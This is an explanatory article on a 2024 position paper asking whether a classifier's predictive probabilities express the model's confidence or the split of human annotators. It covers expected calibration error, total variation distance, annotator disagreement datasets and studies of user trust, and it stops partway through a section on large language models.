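# Do a language model's probabilities express confidence or human disagreement? The 2024 position paper by Baan, Fernández, Plank and Aziz

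## The paper and the question it asks

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as hateful and not hateful, or joyful, angry and sad. Modern classifiers are neural networks that compute a probability for every category before choosing one. Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems, interpret these probabilities as the model's confidence that its answer is correct. Others interpret them as describing how people would divide over the answer. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) describe both interpretations and argue that relying on one set of probabilities for both purposes is limiting.

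Baan, Fernández, Plank and Aziz introduce the problem with a question-answering system that spreads its probability evenly over several candidate answers. They ask whether the even spread means that "all answers are plausible or that this prediction should not be trusted".

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives "What is the capital of Italy?" as an example of a question on which people agree. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of Rome, Milan, Turin and Florence. Only one answer is right, so the even spread reflects a gap in what the system has learned, and it should decline to answer.

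A real user asked Google when the first Harry Potter film came out. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) point out in *AmbigQA* that Wikipedia supports two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Two people could each give one of these dates in good faith. A system that puts 0.5 on each date is about right, and a refusal to answer would withhold something useful. Min and colleagues found more than one acceptable answer for over half of the search questions in their development and test data, often only after annotators had read several Wikipedia pages.

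But a poorly trained system could also put 0.5 on each date, having picked up both from stray text without learning which event the question concerns. Readers can tell what the even spread means for the Italian question only because they already know the answer, and someone who asks a question usually does not.

### From text to a label

Most text classifiers have two parts. The first is a model that takes an input text, *x*, and returns a probability *f*(*k*; *x*) for each label *k* in a list of *K* labels. The probabilities for one input add up to 1 and together form the predictive distribution. The second part is a decision rule that turns this distribution into a single answer, nearly always by picking the label with the highest probability.

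The network does not compute probabilities directly. It computes one raw score per label, *z*, and a function called the softmax converts the scores:

*f*(*k*; *x*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*_K))

With three labels and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the decision rule returns the first label. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 5, 5 and 5 give one third each, as do scores of −5, −5 and −5. An even distribution therefore doesn't show whether the raw scores were all high or all low, and ordinary training attaches no meaning to their overall level anyway.

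The decision rule then discards more information. The distributions (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) lead to the same label. Only the distribution shows how much probability the model gives to its answer and to the alternatives, which is why its meaning matters.

Current language models generate free text, but researchers can easily turn them into classifiers. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, did so with 13 models that accept both images and text. They posed each item as a multiple-choice question with three lettered options and took the model's raw scores for each letter as the next piece of text. They then applied the softmax to these scores and used the most probable letter as the prediction. They also shuffled which letter stood for which label, since models tend to favour particular letters and positions whatever the content. The resulting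 distribution has the same form as an older purpose-built classifier's, and the same question arises about how to read it.

### Annotators, gold labels and human label variation

Researchers train classifiers on examples labelled by annotators, often paid crowdworkers, and measure the classifiers' accuracy against such labels. When several annotators label the same text, researchers usually combine their votes into one official answer, the gold label, most often by majority. If three annotators call a text toxic and two call it harmless, it goes into the dataset as toxic, without the two dissenting votes.

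Plank accepts this practice for questions like the Italian one, but it makes much less sense for "Is this comment toxic?" For such cases, Plank proposed the term human label variation, meaning plausible variation in how people label the same input. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that at most one side can be right, whereas two labels may both be defensible when the text is ambiguous, the judgement is subjective, or several answers are correct. The term excludes errors, which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) defines as labels assigned for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but they cannot remove genuine variation.

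Hate speech and toxicity are the clearest examples. In two online studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found strong links between annotators' identities and beliefs and their toxicity ratings. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A gold label set by majority vote on such posts therefore depends partly on which annotators were recruited.

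Annotators also disagree about emotion. For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues had annotators label 58,000 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". According to figures reproduced in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), at least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but at least three did so on only 31%. The second figure overstates the disagreement. Each comment had only three or five raters, so where there were three, all of them had to agree, and near-synonyms among the 28 options will split votes. Still, a single gold emotion per comment would hide considerable disagreement.

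The task that matters most for this debate is textual entailment, also known as natural language inference (NLI). An annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. There are usually three labels:

- **Entailment:** the hypothesis is true, given the premise.
- **Contradiction:** the hypothesis is false, given the premise.
- **Neutral:** the premise does not settle the matter.

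Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, explained the task to their raters using the example of a woman on a beach with her feet in the water. It follows that she is outside and that she cannot be in her living room. She may or may not have brown hair.

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. NLP researchers use a looser definition, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski take from Dagan and colleagues (2006). Under this definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. Because the definition depends on what human readers infer, it provides no way to decide who is right when careful readers disagree.

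Annotators do disagree. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of several thousand items, many of which had originally received five. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person falls to safety with the parachute. The original five annotators had split three to two, and the gold label was entailment. The 100 new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, so the extra labels did not settle whether gliding under a parachute counts as falling to safety.

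Other items do get a clear majority with more votes. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The first five annotators again split three to two for entailment, but 93 of the next hundred chose neutral, so the early split was a poor guide to the population. The majority label changed for about 25% of the items that Nie and colleagues took from SNLI, an entailment dataset built on image captions. They had picked these items because the original vote was close, and the changed items make up less than 4% of the whole development set.

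Annotator error alone is a poor explanation for the even parachute split, because Nie and colleagues screened their annotators. They required annotators to pass a test of easy items before starting, and blocked those who kept failing hidden items with near-unanimous answers placed throughout the work. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who gathered ratings from 50 people per item, also found that disagreements often persisted as they added raters and supplied more context. Some error surely remains in both datasets.

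With enough labels per item, researchers can estimate the human distribution, which is the share of a population of annotators that would choose each label for a given input. For the parachute item, the estimate is 0.5 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. A model's predictive distribution is also a list of probabilities over the same labels, so it is tempting to compare the two directly.

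A human distribution does not measure how sure the individual people are, because people can be fairly sure of their answers and still disagree. Riedler and colleagues asked five annotators to label 225 entailment items and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Mean confidence was 5.39 on text items with a unanimous label and 4.67 on items that split three to two, which is still well towards the confident end of the scale.

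A division of opinion also doesn't always mean that several answers are acceptable. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of the Earth's shape. In their figures, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, roughly 80% say it is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. Putting 10% on a flat Earth accurately forecasts survey answers, but it is far too high as an estimate of the truth for a model with access to the scientific evidence. Plank's definition requires the variation to be plausible, so it fits the parachute item much better than this one.

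Single gold labels remain common, including in the preference data used to train today's chat models, in which people judge which of two responses is better. Xu and colleagues observe that major public preference datasets use either one annotator per item or a single aggregated label. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets with several annotators per item. In that analysis, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

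### The argument and where it came from

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* is a position paper, a genre in which authors argue for a view and need not report new results. Joris Baan, Raquel Fernández and Wilker Aziz of the University of Amsterdam wrote it with Barbara Plank of LMU Munich and the IT University of Copenhagen. They posted it online in February 2024, and it appeared that March in the short-paper volume of EACL, the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It contains definitions, a reading of earlier literature and recommendations, but no new dataset or experiment. They discuss text classification but think the same issues arise in computer vision and text generation.

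Baan and colleagues start by observing that researchers interpret a model's predictive distribution in two ways and judge its quality by different tests depending on the interpretation. Under the confidence interpretation, which the authors call P1, the probabilities indicate how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Under the human-variation interpretation, P2, they indicate what share of people would give each answer.

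Baan and colleagues see a need for both interpretations. A system that people rely on should be able to signal when it is likely to be wrong, so that it can abstain or pass the case to a person, which they connect with trustworthiness. A system that serves a varied public should also be able to represent the different ways in which people understand a text, which they connect with fairness. The toxicity studies help explain the link to fairness, because a classifier that reproduces only the majority view of one annotator pool leaves out people who judge differently.

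The contested step is the last one, that relying on a single distribution for both jobs is limiting. Consider a moderation system and a comment on which annotators split evenly. If the system outputs 0.5 for toxic and 0.5 for harmless, it matches the human split exactly. But an operator who treats low probabilities as a warning of model failure will flag the comment as one the system could not handle. If the developers then adjust the system to be confident whenever it agrees with the majority, they remove the false warning but also lose the minority view. Baan and colleagues would keep the predictive distribution for human variation and look for the warning about errors elsewhere, for instance in a separate module that predicts mistakes. Their claim is fairly modest, since calling a single distribution limiting does not commit them to saying that it could never be useful for both.

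The paper grew out of Baan's doctoral project, which set out to measure human uncertainty from multiple annotations of the same text. The project ran under the European research network ELLIS, with Fernández as primary host and Plank as exchange host. ELLIS's *Interpretable uncertainty in NLP systems using human uncertainty* lists as one aim finding out whether models' uncertainty estimates come close to the uncertainty in human data. That aim involves both readings of a model's probabilities, as confidence and as human disagreement.

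The same four researchers had already written about confidence and human disagreement in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022). There they criticised a popular way of checking a model's confidence, which scores it against the majority label even where annotators disagree. In the 2024 paper they ask the more basic question of what the probabilities are supposed to represent. Wagner and Abend, who are critical of both papers, say that the 2022 paper treated the share of annotators who choose a label as the correct probability by definition, while the 2024 paper acknowledges that confidence and human label variation are different things.

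## Two readings of the same probabilities and how each is tested

In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues write out the condition that a classifier's probabilities should meet under each reading. Under the confidence reading, researchers check how often the model is right over a group of inputs. Under the human-variation reading, they compare the model with a population of people on each input separately. A classifier can do perfectly on one check and badly on the other.

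### Confidence and expected calibration error

Let *a*(*x*) be the model's answer for an input *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be the probability it gives to that answer, which is the highest in the predictive distribution. The confidence condition is that, for every *q* between 0 and 1,

Pr(*Y* = *a*(*X*) | *c*(*X*) = *q*) = *q*

where *X* is a randomly chosen input and *Y* is its label. In words, among all inputs on which the model's top probability is *q*, a share *q* of its answers should be correct. If a model makes 100 predictions with a top probability of 0.9, then 90 of them should be right. A model that meets the condition is calibrated. The standard version comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who had in mind uses such as a diagnostic network that hands a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low.

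Nobody can check the condition exactly as written, because top probabilities vary continuously and two predictions rarely share the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins, such as all those with a top probability between 0.8 and 0.9. For each bin they compute the accuracy and the average confidence, and they combine the gaps into the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

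Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 of these are correct, so the accuracy is 0.8. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.6, and 28 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.7. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1.

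The absolute values matter because the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, so signed differences would mostly cancel, giving −0.02. The formula printed in the 2024 paper lacks the absolute-value bars, although Guo and colleagues include them, as do Baan and colleagues in their 2022 paper.

Guo and colleagues found that large networks tended to be overconfident. The average confidence of a 110-layer image classifier was much higher than its accuracy, while the two roughly matched for an older five-layer network. They think this happens because a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence.

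Early results for language models were more reassuring. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), Desai and Durrett trained the 2019 language model RoBERTa on SNLI, an entailment dataset based on captions. RoBERTa's ECE was about 0.02 on new SNLI items and 0.04 on entailment items from other kinds of text. However, they scored every prediction against a single gold label, and most SNLI items are not especially contentious.

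### Human variation and total variation distance

The human-variation condition applies to each input *x* and every label *k*:

Pr(*Y* = *k* | *X* = *x*) = *f*(*k*; *x*)

*Y* is now the label that a randomly chosen member of a population would give to this input, so the left-hand side is the human distribution. The condition applies to every label. If 70% of people choose entailment, 20% neutral and 10% contradiction, a model that outputs 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 fails it, even though its top probability is correct.

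Researchers have no single agreed way to measure how far a model falls short. In their 2022 paper, Baan and colleagues relied mainly on total variation distance (TVD). With *h*(*k*; *x*) for the share of people who choose label *k*, it is

TVD(*x*) = ½ Σ |*f*(*k*; *x*) − *h*(*k*; *x*)|

where the sum runs over the labels. Recall the parachute item, on which people split evenly between entailment and neutral. If a model outputs 0.7 for entailment, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 0.6, so the TVD is 0.3. The halving is there because any probability missing from one label must turn up on another, and the sum counts it twice. A TVD of 0.3 means that 0.3 of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

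Some researchers instead compare entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. This can show whether a model's probabilities are about as spread out as people's answers, but it ignores which labels get the probability. If 70% of people choose entailment and 30% choose neutral, while the model gives 30% to entailment and 70% to neutral, the entropies are identical but the TVD is 0.4.

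TVD has a value for every item, so a researcher can find the texts on which a model's probabilities are far from the annotators' split. ECE cannot be used this way, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether 70% confidence was justified. But TVD needs several labels per item, and few datasets have them. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) notes that with one label per input, it is in general impossible to tell how close a model is to the true distribution without assumptions about that distribution. Even five labels give only a crude estimate. If the true split is 70/30, five annotators can only produce shares such as 60/40 or 80/20, so a model with exactly the right probabilities will have a measured TVD of at least 0.1.

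### Two cases where the tests disagree

Suppose annotators split 70/30 between two labels on every item in a dataset, and the model always gives 0.7 to the more popular label and 0.3 to the other. The model matches the human distribution on every item, so its TVD is always 0.

The model's ECE depends on what counts as a correct answer. All the predictions have a confidence of 0.7, so they fall into one bin. If "correct" means matching the majority label, the model's accuracy is 1 and its ECE is |1 − 0.7| = 0.30. If "correct" means matching the label of one randomly drawn annotator, its accuracy is 0.7 and its ECE is 0, apart from sampling noise. The confidence condition alone doesn't specify which definition to use. In the 2022 paper, Baan and colleagues marked the label in this condition with an asterisk to show that it was the majority label, but in the 2024 paper they used a plain *Y*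 in both conditions.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They generated artificial data in three clusters, two on which annotators agreed completely and one on which they split 70/30. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then adjusted its confidence by temperature scaling, a method that Guo and colleagues popularised. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, *T*, before the softmax. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising *T* from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A *T* below 1 makes the distribution more peaked. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so the model gives the same answers as before.

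Tao and colleagues set *T* to 0.62, the value that best fitted the majority labels. The ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE against randomly drawn annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label is always the same in the disputed cluster, so the adjustment pushed the model's confidence in that label towards 1, although only 70% of annotators would have chosen it.

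The tests can also disagree in the other direction, with a model doing well on ECE but badly on TVD. Suppose annotators unanimously label 70 of 100 items A and the other 30 B. A model that ignores the text and outputs 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B on every item will always answer A. It is right 70% of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Majority labels and labels from random annotators give the same result here because the annotators all agree. But the model's probabilities don't match the human distribution on any item. That distribution is (1, 0) on the 70 A items, for a TVD of 0.3, and (0, 1) on the 30 B items, for a TVD of 0.7. The mean TVD is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

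Johnson and colleagues illustrate the same problem with coins. A calibrated predictor might give heads a probability of 50% because it has identified a coin as fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two kinds of coin with opposite biases. Its record over many tosses will look equally good in both cases.

The lazy model misses all the B items, but an accurate model can have the same problem, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) prove in *Beyond calibration*. Suppose that annotators are unanimous for A on half the items and split 60/40 for A on the other half, and that a model outputs 0.8 for A throughout. It picks the majority label every time, so no classifier could be more accurate. A randomly drawn annotator agrees with it 80% of the time, so it is calibrated against individual annotators, but its TVD is 0.2 on every item. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error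 grouping loss, because it arises when a model gives the same confidence to inputs with different true probabilities. They also found it in widely used vision and language networks, particularly on data unlike the training data.

### Why success carries over in only one direction

A simple logical relation between the two conditions follows from Baan and colleagues' equations if *Y* means the label of one randomly drawn annotator in both conditions. The paper does not state this relation.

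Suppose that a model meets the human-variation condition exactly, and take any input on which its top probability is *q*. A share *q* of people would choose the model's answer, so a randomly drawn annotator agrees with the model with probability *q*. This is true of every input with a top probability of *q*, so it is also true of the whole group:

Pr(*Y* = *a*(*X*) | *c*(*X*) = *q*) = average of *f*(*a*(*X*); *X*) over inputs with *c*(*X*) = *q* = *q*

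A model that matches the human label distribution on every item therefore meets the confidence condition, provided the test labels are drawn at random from the human labels. With majority labels, the model that reproduces every 70/30 split fails the condition by 0.30. A model can also meet the confidence condition without matching the human distribution, as the lazy model does with a mean TVD of 0.42.

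A similar argument covers models that are only approximately right. On any one item, the probability a model gives its top answer differs from the share of people who would give that answer by at most the TVD. Averaging over a bin can shrink these gaps but cannot enlarge them, so with enough items the ECE against random annotators cannot exceed the mean TVD. A model with a mean TVD of 0.05 will therefore have an ECE of about 0.05 or less, but its mean TVD could be much higher than 0.05 and still produce the same ECE.

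The guarantee concerns agreement with people, which is not always the same as being right, as with the survey on the Earth's shape.

### What happened on real data

The clearest demonstration on real data is in the 2022 paper by Baan and colleagues. They used the 1,514 SNLI items in ChaosNLI, for which Nie and colleagues had collected about 100 annotations each. They compared RoBERTa with an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that outputs the observed human distribution for every item. The oracle scored worse than RoBERTa against majority labels, with an ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.14. The oracle always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, and its ECE is the gap between 1 and the average majority share of about 0.75. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its mean TVD fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The 0.03 is optimistic because Baan and colleagues chose the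 temperature on the test items to give the method its best possible ECE. After scaling, fewer items had a very large TVD, but fewer also had a TVD near 0.

The small change in TVD is not surprising, because temperature scaling divides every item's scores by the same constant *T*. This cannot change RoBERTa's top label, which differed from the majority label on about 26% of the items. It also cannot flatten the distribution on disputed items while leaving it sharp on clear ones.

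More flexible adjustments may do better. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tests a correction with 12 adjustable numbers, where temperature scaling has only one, on labels for the severity of cyberbullying. Fitting it to annotators' label distributions reduced the distance between the model and the human distribution by 27% to 51%, depending on the measure. Fitting it only to majority labels achieved nearly as much, 25% to 44%. This makes sense if the model starts out badly overconfident, since spreading its probability more evenly will then tend to improve its fit to both the majority labels and the human distribution. In the 2022 experiment, temperature scaling reduced mean TVD by about 15%. The tasks and models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the weak result in 2022 was partly due to temperature scaling.

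Tao and colleagues found something similar on ChaosNLI with a larger version of RoBERTa. Its ECE against randomly drawn annotators was 27.8% before temperature scaling. Scaling with majority labels reduced this to 10.6%, although it had made calibration worse in their artificial example. Choosing *T* to fit the full human distributions reduced it to 3.2%, and using a single randomly drawn annotation per item worked just as well, at 2.8%. Only the target differed between these methods, so most of the error left after ordinary temperature scaling came from using majority labels.

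In response to the oracle result, Baan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that researchers should stop measuring calibration against the majority label where people disagree, and should compare distributions item by item instead. Tao and colleagues keep ECE but replace the majority label with a randomly drawn one, arguing that this reflects the overconfidence a user would meet when checking an answer against one person's judgement. Their version no longer gives the oracle an absurdly poor score, but it is still an average over groups, so the lazy model would pass it.

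Recent evaluations report both kinds of result. Riedler and colleagues scored their models on accuracy against the majority label and also on total variation distance from the human distribution. Two of the models matched the majority on more than 90% of the text items, but across the models, uncertainty was only weakly related to human uncertainty. Each item had five annotators, so noise in the human figures may partly explain the weak relationship.

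### Explanations of calibration that fit both readings

Baan and colleagues point out that researchers often explain calibration in words that fit either reading. One of their examples is from Desai and Durrett, who wrote that when a calibrated model assigns an event a 70% probability, "the event should occur 70% of the time". For an entailment item, the event could be that a person labels it as entailment (the human-variation reading) or that the model's answer is correct (the confidence reading).

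Desai and Durrett clarify later in their paper that a model should get 70 out of 100 such predictions right. Guo and colleagues also wrote that a calibrated confidence "represents a true probability", but immediately gave an example about the share of correct predictions. The loose wording is therefore weak evidence that either group was confused about what it was measuring. It is more likely to mislead readers who remember it but not the definition.

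In another of the quoted definitions, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call a classifier calibrated if its probabilities "match the true probabilities of correct class assignments". Baan and colleagues note that either an annotator or the model could be the one assigning the class. Perez-Lebel and colleagues had already criticised the same sentence in 2022 for a different reason that applies even under the confidence reading. Calibration only makes a model's probabilities match the average rate within a group of inputs. For the lazy model, that rate is 0.7, while the true probability of label A is 1 for some items and 0 for the rest.

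## What supports each reading and what limits it

Baan and colleagues think that the usual way of training classifiers gives no built-in support to the confidence reading and a little to the human-variation reading. They also describe practical problems with each reading, mostly in how researchers measure calibration and collect labels.

### The argument from training

Researchers usually train classifiers by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the labels in the training data as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise a loss, which for a text *x* with the recorded label *y* is −log *f*(*y*; *x*). The loss is 0 if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

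Suppose 100 annotators label the same comment, 70 as toxic and 30 as harmless, and the model gives toxic a probability of *p*. The average loss over the 100 labels is

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 for *p* = 0.5, 0.61 for *p* = 0.7 and 0.76 for *p* = 0.9. It is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.7, the share of annotators who chose toxic. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes the model towards the human distribution, as the human-variation reading requires.

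The argument against the confidence reading is that training produces a single function from texts to probabilities. Other functions might fit the training data about equally well but give different answers for a new comment. That would be a reason to doubt the model's answer, but the trained function contains no record of the alternatives. Bayesian methods keep a range of plausible functions. Baan and colleagues conclude that most NLP systems are trained "without mechanism or incentive to represent uncertainty about their own correctness".

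They are right about the mechanism, but training also encourages some calibration. A model that matches the human distribution on every text is also calibrated against randomly drawn annotators, so training that improves the match will tend to improve calibration too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves a more direct link for language models, showing that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its loss. For example, if the answers a model gives with 0.9 confidence are right only 70% of the time, lowering those confidences towards 0.7 would reduce the loss, so minimising the loss favours the change.

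Training doesn't guarantee calibration, though. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) gives an example in which logistic regression, a simple classifier, minimises its loss but is miscalibrated, although a constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. The paper also notes that deep networks are often surprisingly well calibrated. But Guo and colleagues found that a network can fit its training examples so closely that it becomes overconfident on new ones.

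The confidence reading therefore has more support from training than Baan and colleagues allow, at least for averages over texts similar to the training data. Their point about the single function matters more for unusual texts, where good average results on familiar texts give the reading little support. They also accept that a test can be useful even if nobody designed the model to pass it.

### Learning variation from single labels

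The argument that a model's probabilities express human disagreement works best when many people label each text, but most datasets record only one label per text. The loss on such a text is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1, regardless of how other people would have labeled the text.

Baan and colleagues acknowledge that when each text has only one label, a model can learn variation in labelling only as a by-product of limits on how closely it fits the data. For example, 100 annotators might each label one of 100 similar comments, with 70 choosing toxic and 30 choosing harmless. If the model cannot tell the comments apart, its best prediction for each is a 0.7 probability of being toxic. A large enough network could instead memorise all 100 labels.

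The training argument supports the human-variation reading when the labels come from individual annotators, but much less when they are majority votes. If 70% of annotators label each of 100 comments toxic, all 100 go into the dataset as toxic, and maximum likelihood pushes the model towards a probability of 1 rather than 0.7.

A model trained only on majority labels can still learn something about disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained the language model DeBERTa on majority labels from ChaosNLI, the entailment dataset with 100 annotations per item. On new items, the entropy of the model's probabilities correlated at 0.49 with the entropy of the human labels, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. One likely reason is that majority labels are harder to predict on contentious items, so the model learns to spread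 its probability more widely there.

### Calibration scores and users' trust

One weakness of ECE, even where annotators agree, is that it depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions with a confidence of 0.82, of which 46 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.98, of which 44 are right. If all 100 fall in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.9, so the ECE is 0. If the two groups fall in separate bins, each bin has a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. Very narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If each bin holds a single prediction, a perfectly calibrated model with 0.9 confidence will have an average gap of 0.18, because the gap is 0.1 for the 90% of predictions that are right and 0.9 for the rest.

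ECE also leaves out every probability except the highest. A moderation system might give a comment 0.6 for harmless and 0.4 for spam, or 0.6 for harmless and 0.4 for a violent threat. The ECE would be the same in both cases, even though the difference matters a great deal to a moderator.

A good calibration score over a dataset may also be a poor guide to any one prediction, because of the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues described. A model's answers at 0.9 confidence could be right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on sarcastic comments, so someone with a sarcastic comment would be wrong to rely on the 0.9.

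Baan and colleagues ask whether ECE can identify the systems that people find more trustworthy. They knew of studies on showing users a model's probabilities, but of none that compared users' reactions to models with different calibration scores. One study they cite comes close. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that just five miscalibrated examples affected how much people trusted a system afterwards. Five such examples among thousands of predictions would hardly change the ECE. The study also found that miscalibration on one type of input reduced trust on others.

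In the more direct comparisons made so far, better calibration has not made people report more trust, but it can improve their decisions. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 participants identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI system. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, and only 26% of participants with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident. However, advice from the calibrated system raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident system and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

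In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about any miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the system's predictions, and their final results were no better.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested rain forecasts with 150 people and loan decisions with 175. Recalibration cut the models' expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Recalibration alone didn't change people's trust ratings or the correlation between their decisions and the displayed probabilities. The correlation increased only when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers for how people tend to misjudge probabilities. This doesn't contradict the result on city photographs, because a correlation barely changes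 when all the probabilities move up or down together. People could follow two sets of numbers equally closely and still make better decisions with one of them.

People can also learn to correct for poor calibration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 participants to judge from an AI system's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. Participants with an overconfident system improved from 55% to 87% accuracy, about the same final level as those with a well-calibrated one. When higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The conditions were favourable for learning. The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers very well, and participants always found out promptly whether the system was right, which few people who use a classifier do.

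### The data behind a human distribution

The main obstacle to the human-variation reading is the data. Kohli notes that most benchmarks have only three to five annotators per item, and Baan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many are enough.

Kohli's results suggest that the number of annotators needed per item depends on the purpose. Kohli trained models on labels from random subsets of the ChaosNLI annotators and measured how much of the improvement from using all 100 remained. Three annotators per item gave 81% of the improvement in the overall match to the human distribution, and ten gave 91%. Three gave 51% of the improvement in identifying which items people disagree about, ten gave 74% and 50 gave 98%. A few annotators are enough to estimate the share of the most popular label, but estimating the shares of rarer labels takes more. The numbers needed in practice may be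 somewhat higher, since Kohli used all 100 annotations on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) reports clear benefits from an average of six annotations per image. But each image showed a single digit, and annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, which gives more information than one label.

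Plausible variation is also hard to separate from noise. If everyone would agree on an item but each of five annotators has a 5% chance of labeling it differently by mistake, at least one will dissent on about 23% of such items, and two or more on only about 2%. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, therefore built a set of contentious items from those with at least two dissenters. This excludes most mistakes, but also items where only one annotator held a reasonable minority view. *VariErr NLI* (2024) takes a more careful approach for entailment by having annotators explain each label. An explanation can show whether an unusual label comes from a different interpretation or a mistake, but collecting explanations takes more work.

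Even a perfectly measured human distribution can hide subgroups. If one group of annotators always calls a phrase toxic and an equally large group always calls it harmless, the distribution is 50/50, just as it would be if every annotator were undecided. If the researchers recruit four times as many people from the first group as from the second, it becomes 80/20, although nobody's opinion has changed.

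If the annotators are unrepresentative, a model that reproduces their views will only reproduce their bias more precisely. This is a problem for the claim that representing human variation makes a system fairer. Baan and colleagues accept that the data are crucial, and ask how researchers recruit annotators, how diverse the annotators are and what guidelines they follow. They say that NLP researchers commonly leave these factors uncontrolled.

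They cite several responses. If researchers have information about the annotators, they can predict labels for each subgroup or even each individual. A moderation system could then report that one group is likely to find a comment offensive and another is not. Without that information, researchers can train models on several labels per text, or on annotators' ratings of their own confidence. They can also study one source of variation, such as ambiguous wording, and design a method for it.

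None of this by itself makes a system's decisions fairer. The minority view affects them only if someone uses the full distribution and not just the most probable label, for instance by sending divisive comments to a human moderator.

### How closely language models match people

Large language models learn from text by many people, so they might predict how annotators will divide without any special training. Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot responses, turning each into a yes/no question. They tried 60 setups, combining five model sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, three types of reasoning, two ways of obtaining a distribution, and prompts with or without examples.

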